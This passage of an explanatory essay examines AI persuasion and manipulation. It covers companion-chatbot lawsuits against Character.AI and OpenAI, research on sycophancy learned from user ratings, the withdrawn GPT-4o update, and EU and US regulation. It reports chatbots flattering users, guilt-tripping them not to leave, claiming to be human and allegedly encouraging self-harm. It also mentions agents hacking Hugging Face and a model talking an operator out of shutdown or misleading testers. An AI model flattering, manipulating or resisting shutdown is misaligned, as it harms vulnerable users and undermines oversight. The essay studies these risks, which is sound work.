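### From paid participants to real life

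The people in these trials chose to take part and were paid, so they had a reason to stay in conversations that people outside a survey could leave. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in both papers that the long, fact-filled conversations that work best may be the hardest to get people to sit through. Each participant also heard from only one advocate, while voters hear from the other side too.

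If a campaign's chatbot moves people by 13 points but only one voter in 100 has a full conversation with it, the average shift across the electorate is about 0.13 points. If the effect fades as it did in the 2026 trials, about 0.02 points remain after ten months. A weak message that reaches everybody could easily produce a larger average shift.

However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so they don't have to be paid to listen. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, though the quiz suggests that people also learn to discount an AI that has misled them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that relationships can make messages unusually effective, but their persuaders and participants were strangers. A trusted assistant might persuade people more than the trials suggest, or a friend might persuade them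 more than the AI, but the trials included neither.

### Telling manipulation from persuasion

Experiments on chatbot manipulation would be better if they measured whether the chatbot's influence depends on the person's own judgement. Researchers can't tell whether a chatbot manipulated someone from a shift in the person's opinion or a count of manipulative tactics.

The quiz design offers one way to do this. Let *T* be the share of wrong answers that honest arguments correct, and *F* the share of right answers that dishonest arguments turn wrong. If people accepted only arguments they had successfully checked, *F* would be close to zero. If only the persuader's skill mattered, *F* would equal *T*. For Claude, *T* was roughly 41% and *F* roughly 22%, so *F* was about halfway between zero and *T*. *F* captures the damage from both trickery and lies, but it isn't a pure measure of bypassed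 reasoning, because someone can reason well from a false claim they couldn't check.

Persuasion on policy questions needs a different test, because there are no right answers to count. Researchers could vary the number of claims and their quality separately. If twenty weak claims persuade people as well as twenty strong ones, people are probably responding to the number of claims, not their quality.

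Researchers could also ask participants to reconsider. After the conversation, half would see which of the chatbot's claims were false, the strongest case for the other side, and the goal the chatbot was pursuing. The other half would spend the same time on something unrelated, to account for opinions drifting back on their own. Suppose the chatbot moves both groups by 12 points, and the shift then falls to 4 in the first group and 10 in the second. The 6-point difference is the part of the influence that people reject once they can examine it. This test would fit the view that autonomy requires a person to be able to endorse, on reflection, what moved them. It is imperfect, since people may cling to an opinion out of pride or reject a good argument because they resent having been steered.

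People who know that an experiment may try to mislead them will probably be more careful than usual, so a trial with full consent may underestimate what covert manipulation can do. The Reddit researchers avoided this problem by not asking for consent. Other researchers could reduce it by asking volunteers to join a series of studies over several months, on the understanding that some will involve hidden persuasion and that they will learn afterwards which ones did. Most volunteers would probably stop looking for the persuasion by the third or fourth routine questionnaire.

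## Companion chatbots as a case for both traditions

In the persuasion trials, paid volunteers talked to an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes. People who treat a chatbot as a friend or partner may talk to it every day for months and tell it things they tell nobody else. Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives who used chatbots this way. Ethicists and consumer lawyers see these cases as manipulation by design, while safety researchers see the behavior they expect from systems that learn to please people. Most public information about the conversations comes from the families' complaints, which give only their side. As of October 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

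### The case against Character.AI

Character.AI is an app that lets people chat with AI characters, some taken from fiction and some written by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired both founders. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), she alleged that the app was a defective product that tricked children into confiding in it. Her claims included negligence, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability, under which even a careful manufacturer can owe damages for an unreasonably dangerous design.

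In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out allegations that the app's characters typed "Uhm" and stuttered to seem nervous, and that the app displayed an ellipsis as if someone were typing. Many characters allegedly insisted that they were real people. One, based on a *Game of Thrones* figure, allegedly told Megan Garcia's son, Sewell, to stay faithful to it and not to entertain romantic interest from other women. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that a chatbot had also claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and that no chatbot had urged her son to seek help from a person when he mentioned suicidal thoughts.

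The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so Conway made no finding in her May 2025 ruling about what the chatbot did or whether it contributed to Sewell's death.

The companies defended themselves mainly with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and compared the characters to those in video games, which courts have protected. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but declined to decide so early in the case that the chatbot's output was protected. Legal Newsline quotes her as saying that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech.

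The judge also ruled that the app counted as a product for those of Garcia's claims that concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, including claims against Google as the maker of a component.

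Free-speech advocates think Conway was wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar suits against other media for decades. A family generally can't sue a novelist because a book deepened a reader's despair. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot that remembers a user, answers him and asks him to be faithful. But a human pen friend could do all that too, and the law would normally treat the letters as speech.

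The dispute never reached a higher court. In January 2026 Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle, as did the families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not available (Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). According to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, Character.AI and Google did not admit liability. A few months before the settlement, Character.AI had said it would stop letting under-18s hold back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

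### The suits against OpenAI

ChatGPT is a general assistant, but many people use it as a confidant. Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life, and his parents, Matt and Maria, brought a case against OpenAI in 2025. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts and encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of the product. "Misuse" here means using a product in ways its maker doesn't allow, not using AI to harm other people.

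In early 2026 a California court grouped Raine's case with 11 others under one judge in San Francisco. The lawyers' request described eight of the cases, including five that involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). The plaintiffs attack what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design". OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", which matters because product liability law covers products, not services (National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026)). Grouping the cases did not decide whether the design was at fault or whether ChatGPT is a product.

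More suits followed, and over 20 were pending against OpenAI by June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions before he killed his mother and himself. In April a federal judge let that case continue alongside a state case over his mother's death, without ruling on the allegations (*OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Legal Newsline, 2026). In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits that it expects to join the San Francisco group. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the other two concern adults, now recovering, who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

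Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI connects both traditions' concerns more directly than any other case. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue the company. It alleges that ChatGPT is negligently designed, that OpenAI misrepresented its safety, and that distributing it is a public nuisance. The state cites a memory feature that is on by default and a free version that doesn't check users' ages (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). OpenAI moved the case to federal court, and in September a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

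On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked the court for a temporary order against OpenAI. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would bar the company from letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to solicit engagement, misrepresenting it as having human attributes it lacks, offering it to minors in Florida, and developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. In support, the state cited the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a former researcher's warning about superintelligence. The ban on prolonging conversations comes from the literature on dark patterns and the ban on unapproved models from the debate about losing control of AI, but the state's lawyers list them together without saying whether they address the same danger. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training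 of its most capable models and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards.

### Why a verdict about Instagram matters

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers blamed features the companies had built, including infinite scroll and beauty filters, rather than the posts she saw (Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*).

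They chose this theory because Section 230, a US law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Blaming the feed's design avoids that protection and also answers a First Amendment defence, since a scrolling mechanism expresses no opinion. On 9 June the trial judge rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman regardless of its content (Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026)). Meta expects to win on appeal, so the theory could still be rejected.

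Chatbot plaintiffs have an easier time with Section 230, because the company's own model wrote the words. They may find it harder to separate design from content. A platform can turn off infinite scroll without changing any posts, but a chatbot's tendency to agree appears only in what it writes. If a court treats each flattering sentence as expression, plaintiffs may have little of the design left to sue over. If it treats the tendency to flatter as a property of the product, like a car that pulls to the left, the verdict is a close precedent. Conway's ruling in the Garcia case leaned towards the second view but did not settle the question.

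Courts that apply design-defect law often ask whether the maker had a feasible safer design. This can be technically difficult to show because, as National Law Review notes, developers may be unable to link a particular output to any identifiable piece of programming. But a plaintiff doesn't need to find the line of code that produced a sentence. It could be enough to show that the same model behaves better with a different training signal.

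### Goodbyes, anger and curiosity

The audit of farewells described earlier found manipulative replies in five of six companion apps. Its lead researcher, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the Character.AI founder), and his colleagues also ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults to test whether such replies work. After participants chatted with a companion and said goodbye, it replied either neutrally or with one of the manipulative tactics. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

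The researchers attributed people's staying to curiosity, for instance when the chatbot hinted that it had something to show them, and to anger at the pressure, rather than to enjoyment. The tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

These results could help explain where such replies come from. A company that measures session length would see the pleas as a success, while one that measures whether users are still there after three months might see them as a failure. Looking further ahead gave the system in the invented video app more reason to manipulate people, but it might give a companion chatbot less. Users who feel angry are unlikely to give a thumbs-up, so a chatbot trained only on ratings would have little reason to learn guilt trips and more reason to learn flattery.

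### Who becomes dependent

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two related studies of emotional reliance on ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated tools to look for emotional cues in over three million conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users were more likely to report signs of dependence.

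The companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. The researchers assigned each person to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. In every group, people who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end.

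The researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, so that finding may reflect lonely people talking to it more rather than harm from the chatbot. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

The randomised parts of the study give limited support to the idea that a charming design creates dependence. At low levels of use, people who used either voice seemed slightly less lonely and dependent than those who used text, but this advantage faded with heavy use, particularly for the neutral voice. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent. However, average use was only about five minutes a day, far less than the hours described in the lawsuits.

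### Learning to agree

Safety researchers were studying sycophancy before the lawsuits began. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that, in the human preference data developers train on, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. Both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. But some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human feedback can't be its only source.

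In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, people who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train on such reactions, each round can make the next model more flattering.

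A 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how quickly this can happen. OpenAI released it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users posted examples of absurd praise. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

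An invented example shows how a small change in weights could do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-ups have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The candid answer scores higher when *w* is below one third. Raising *w* from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore makes training favour flattery, even though nobody has decided that the model should flatter.

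According to OpenAI's account of its testing, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The company didn't design the flattery, but it chose to trust the evaluations and the user trial over its testers' unease.

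### Conversations that users rate highly

*Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, provides evidence from ordinary use. Another model sorted the conversations by whether they risked distorting the user's beliefs, leading them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or leading them to act against their values. The researchers call this risk "disempowerment potential", which is close to the philosophers' idea of lost autonomy.

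About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort value judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort actions. Milder cases were much more common, at around one in 50 to one in 70. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and rose over the period studied. In some severe cases, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged.

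Users often invited this by asking what they should think or do and accepting the answer without much resistance, and they rated such conversations more favourably than others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message they regretted. They stayed high for people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because those people didn't know the beliefs were false.

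The study measured potential harm and couldn't follow users after they closed the chat. It covered only Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell as a companion, and Anthropic's own model did the sorting. Still, a company has more reason to play down this sort of finding about its product than to exaggerate it.

### What users gain

Many people say that these chatbots help them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which Julian De Freitas led before his work on farewells, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In one experiment, the benefit recurred each day for a week. Feeling heard explained much of the benefit. A week is too short to show whether people come to rely on the chatbot instead of friends.

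Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These are about 30 self-reports with no comparison group, so they don't prove that the app saved anyone. The accounts of bereaved parents also lack a comparison group, and a fair assessment has to take both kinds of evidence seriously.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026 (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). Supporters can read the protest as evidence that the model gave people something valuable. A safety researcher would notice that users' affection delayed the retirement of a system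 its developer wanted to replace. Kirk and colleagues had warned that attachment could weaken people's control over AI systems, and here it did so on a small scale, though nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to bring this about.

### What the companies say

Besides free speech, the defendants' strongest argument is that suicide usually has several causes, and some people who die by suicide will have used a popular chatbot shortly beforehand even if it did them no harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The number supports the company's argument that a death after a conversation doesn't prove the conversation caused it. But with so many people at risk, even a small deterioration in how a chatbot answers them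 could lead to many deaths.

Lawyers will probably argue over each plaintiff's history. In the California social media cases, the parties have already disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). A troubled history weakens the claim that a product caused the harm, but it can strengthen the claim that the product exploited a vulnerable person.

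OpenAI also says that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, and that it works continuously on its safeguards (Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026)). It has denied building the product to hold attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people accomplish what they came for, but also that it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. Someone may return every day because the chatbot is useful or because they can't stay away, and counting visits doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

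Character.AI pointed to safety features such as a separate model for under-18s, disclaimers and notifications about time spent on the app. State law may also bar some claims regardless of the evidence. A federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires physical injury for a product liability claim (Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*).

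### Two readings of the same conversations

On one reading, companion chatbots are defective products that companies built for engagement. Garcia alleges that Character.AI marketed its characters as "AIs that feel alive" and encouraged minors to spend hours a day with them, and that its app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds until 2024. The typing ellipsis supports her case because a model can't learn to display one in an app's interface, so somebody had to program it. If she proved these facts, Susser and colleagues could easily classify the conduct as manipulation, since the company would have concealed what it was doing and targeted a known weakness of adolescents.

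On the other reading, the systems learned to please users. ChatGPT could have confirmed a man's belief that his mother was spying on him without anyone at OpenAI wanting it to, simply because people prefer agreement and training rewards what people prefer. The GPT-4o episode fits this reading well, because the flattery embarrassed the company and it withdrew the update within days. The plaintiffs' phrase "sycophantic design" implies that someone planned a learned tendency, though they could fairly answer that choosing the reward was itself a design decision.

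Several facts fit both readings. The characters' "Uhm" could come from an instruction to sound human or from the model's training dialogue. Garcia's complaint cites press reports that Character.AI fed usage data back into training, so its models may also have learned from their users. If the company favoured data from long conversations, its engagement motive would have shaped what the models learned.

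Neither reading explains every case. A chatbot playing a character from a violent fictional romance might demand loyalty because characters in such stories do. Users also write many of Character.AI's characters and give themselves invented personas, and Conway noted that it was uncertain how much a persona affected the conversation. Even when a plea comes from a user's script or imitates fiction, a child who receives it may not be able to treat it as fiction.

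### Evidence that would separate them

Internal documents would show what the companies meant to do. An instruction to discourage users from leaving, or a product plan with targets for session length, would support the engagement reading. The Nation reports that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots once permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it. This establishes that people at the company approved the policy, but not that it caused any particular conversation.

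A company's public documents can matter too. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died after reducing her medication, allege that ChatGPT planned the reduction and urged her to keep it from her doctors. Their lawyers compare two parts of OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. The rulebook makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users can't override, but gives less authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. A court that accepts the comparison could find that OpenAI chose which harms to guard against most strictly, even if it never chose the harmful advice. The claims remain unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and noted that it has since discontinued the model.

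Training records would show which signals the developers rewarded, how much weight each had, and whether the company used retention figures to choose between versions, and so what the system could have learned. Rewarding thumbs-up ratings could have taught the chatbot to flatter users, and rewarding session length could have taught it to guilt-trip users who try to end a chat. A company that rewarded neither would have a good argument that its chatbot's pleas came from somewhere else.

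An ablation would test the cause directly. In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and see what changes. Suppose an app uses guilt trips in 34% of its farewells, and its developer makes three further versions, with these invented results:

| | Ordinary training | Training that also rewards long chats |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral instructions** | 2% | 28% |
| **Instructions to discourage leaving** | 6% | 34% |

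Deleting the instructions from the full product would lower the rate only from 34% to 28%, while removing the reward would lower it to 6%, so the system mostly learned the behaviour from the reward. If instead the instructions alone produced 28% and the reward alone 6%, the behaviour would come mostly from what somebody wrote. If the rate were already close to 34% with neither instructions nor reward, the cause would lie in the text the model learned from or in the characters that users created. The same results could answer the legal question of whether a safer design is feasible, because the version with a 2% rate would be one, provided it still did what users wanted.

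Researchers should also run the versions on different simulated users. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to behave badly with the 2% of users who rewarded that behavior and not with the others. A guilt trip that every user gets looks more like a script, whereas one that appears mainly after users mention being lonely suggests that the system learned to tell users apart or was instructed to.

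Outsiders can't do most of this, because they don't have the training data or earlier versions of the models. Garcia told senators that Character.AI had refused to let her see her son's last messages, saying they were trade secrets. The settlement then ended the case before a trial could reveal how the company trained its system. The San Francisco cases may get further, since the plaintiffs are likely to ask for internal safety evaluations and records of known risks. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

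OpenAI may already have what it needs for one of these tests. If it kept both the April 2025 update and the version it restored, it could retrain the update without the thumbs-up reward and test all three models in the same simulated conversations, including ones with users who describe delusions or despair. The comparison would show how much of the flattery came from that reward. It would be less useful for explaining the deaths, since many of the conversations in the lawsuits took place over months and with other versions of the model.

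## Whether the same remedies work for both

If one rule stopped all of a chatbot's pleas, it would matter less whether they came from a script or a training signal. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a rule. Article 5 bans certain AI practices outright, including two that concern influence over people. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on them two days later. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

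### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5(1)(a) makes it illegal to sell, deploy or use an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
- The distortion appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made.
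- Significant harm to those people or to others results, or is reasonably likely to.

Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, notes that the conditions for prohibition are cumulative, so a system that meets all but one of them stays legal.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but the conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm still apply. A feed that targeted insecure teenagers could fall under this clause even if everything it showed them was true.

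The phrase "objective or effect" matters most for learned manipulation, because "effect" covers a company that trained only for clicks and distorted people's behaviour as a result. "Objective" covers a company that set out to distort it. Recital 29, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adds that neither the provider nor the deployer has to intend the harm.

"Purposefully" is harder to apply. It could mean that a person chose the technique, which would exclude most learned manipulation. It could also describe a technique aimed at bypassing someone's judgement, whoever or whatever selected it. The wider reading fits better with "objective or effect" and the recital.

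The Act also takes a middle position on concealment. The guidelines treat subliminal techniques as inherently covert, but the recital extends the ban to cases where people are aware of a technique and still can't resist it, according to another article in the Future of Privacy Forum series. Susser and colleagues would call those cases coercion, and Gorin's recovering alcoholic would be a fairly good example.

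Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with an adult not to go to bed, and she stays up half an hour later than she wanted to. The plea is arguably manipulative, it distorts her behaviour, and it leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. But losing half an hour of sleep is hardly significant harm, so the chatbot stays legal. If the same plea kept a depressed 15-year-old up late for most of a school term, the harm could be significant enough to meet the last condition too. Krook's worry about harm that builds up slowly concerns the many cases between these two.

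The ban could also cover a system that talks its operator out of a shutdown, because the harm may fall on people other than the operator. The effect is enough, so nobody has to decide whether the system intended anything. However, the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service. The ban therefore wouldn't cover a model that misled an engineer during its own testing, which is one of the situations that safety researchers worry about most.

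### European rules on interfaces

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, another EU law, forbids online platforms to design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not require significant harm. It leaves two large gaps, because it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers.

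Enforcement against engagement design is at an early stage. In July 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may breach the Digital Services Act, according to Fakti's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains the proposal article by article. Article 10 would extend a ban much like the one in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act to every trader with an online interface. An annex would list designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide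 turnover.

The annex starts with ten designs, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras, nagging pop-ups and deliberately complicated ways of refusing (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Complicated refusals are a better target than countdown timers, because obstruction was among the most effective tactics in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, while urgency did not increase sales.

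The proposal is much more lenient toward designs that keep people using a product. Article 17 would require companies to let users switch off four features, which Infobae's *La Unión Europea propuso que los usuarios puedan apagar el desplazamiento infinito* (2026) lists as autoplay without real pauses, notifications unrelated to the user's activity, rewards or penalties for frequency of use, and insistent messages in which a chatbot simulates a personal relationship. The bedtime plea fits the last of these almost exactly.

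Stanciuc reports that the duty covers features designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use. Like "effect" in the AI Act, "reasonably foreseen" can cover unintended results, so a company that never planned for its chatbot to plead could still have a duty to offer the switch.

Critics object that the features would stay on until somebody turns them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered making them off by default and rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. A Dutch Green member of the European Parliament called the opt-out a "historic mistake", according to the Brussels Times' *European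 Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*.

Research on defaults supports the critics. If one user in ten changes a setting, autoplay that is on by default with an off switch keeps running for 90% of users, while autoplay that is off by default would run for only 10%. Some of the 90% like autoplay, and the first design saves them from having to turn it on. But the people with the least control over their viewing are probably not the most likely to go through the settings.

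The two sides also read the proposal's treatment of vulnerability differently. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. Article 5(3) would add any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that exhaustion, money trouble or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure, and a test of gravity may leave out ordinary bad weeks. A system that learns when each person is easiest to sway would exploit those weeks.

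Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal, which would apply only 12 months after becoming law. This proposal and a separate one on children would put the term "addictive design" into the operative part of an EU law for the first time, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

### Children and companion chatbots

The Commission published its proposal on children, the EU KIDS Act, on 17 September 2026. Article 14 would require AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but very small providers would have to keep monitoring them afterwards.

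Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, sees this as a move from regulating what a chatbot says to regulating how its relationship with the user develops. A companion chatbot might tell a child that it missed them yesterday and promise to be there tomorrow, and neither message would be harmful on its own. He also identifies a gap in Article 14, which does not expressly address how developers train the model, although training can produce the warmth and agreeableness that make a chatbot feel like a friend.

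Article 14 would also stop chatbots from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Without this exception, a chatbot couldn't act on an earlier mention of suicide.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine, if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

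An earlier draft of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways to increase engagement, but legislators removed those provisions. The remaining provisions mostly address emergencies and deception about what the chatbot is. None of them would stop a chatbot that is open about being a machine from pleading with its user at bedtime to keep talking. The break reminder would also miss many people, because someone who opens the app for ten minutes, twenty times a day, may never trigger it.

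### Enforcement in the United States

The United States has no general ban on manipulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, relies on its power over unfair and deceptive practices and on a 2010 statute about online subscriptions. Its largest dark-pattern case ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed, a few days into a trial, to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

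The FTC accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in its Prime service without their consent and making it hard for them to leave. Amazon settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime. The old button made customers say they didn't want free shipping, which is an example of what Mathur and colleagues call confirmshaming.

The FTC could build its case against Amazon partly because designers leave records. Its complaint noted that Amazon's staff had called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. If a company's chatbot learned to obstruct cancellations without being designed to, the company would not have this kind of evidence in its files. An investigator would need training records and test results, and would have to know how to interpret them.

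State governments have gone further than the FTC on engagement. In August 2026 Meta settled with 29 states and accepted a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram for teenagers, according to Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet*. One advantage of a time cap over a list of forbidden features is that it works the same way whether a designer or a training procedure found the trick that keeps teenagers watching. It is also crude, since it cuts off useful and compulsive use alike.

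### What AI companies promise to watch for

Safety frameworks are documents in which AI companies say which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) includes a critical capability level for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI.

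Google calls this level exploratory and says that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security for models at this level, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society has ways of defending itself.

The level belongs to the framework's section on misuse, which deals with hostile people using Google's models. Misalignment has its own section and its own test, which is whether a model has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

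This division has practical consequences:

| | Harmful manipulation (misuse) | Stealth and situational awareness (misalignment) |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose conduct Google assesses** | Hostile users or thieves | The model itself |
| **Harm that triggers safeguards** | Severe | Significant |
| **Use inside Google** | The review of safeguards isn't required | The review covers high-risk uses |
| **How often the model misbehaves unprompted** | Not a listed factor | A listed factor |
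| **Typical safeguards** | Refusal training, account checks, monitoring | Limits on what the model can do, auditing, alignment training, monitoring |

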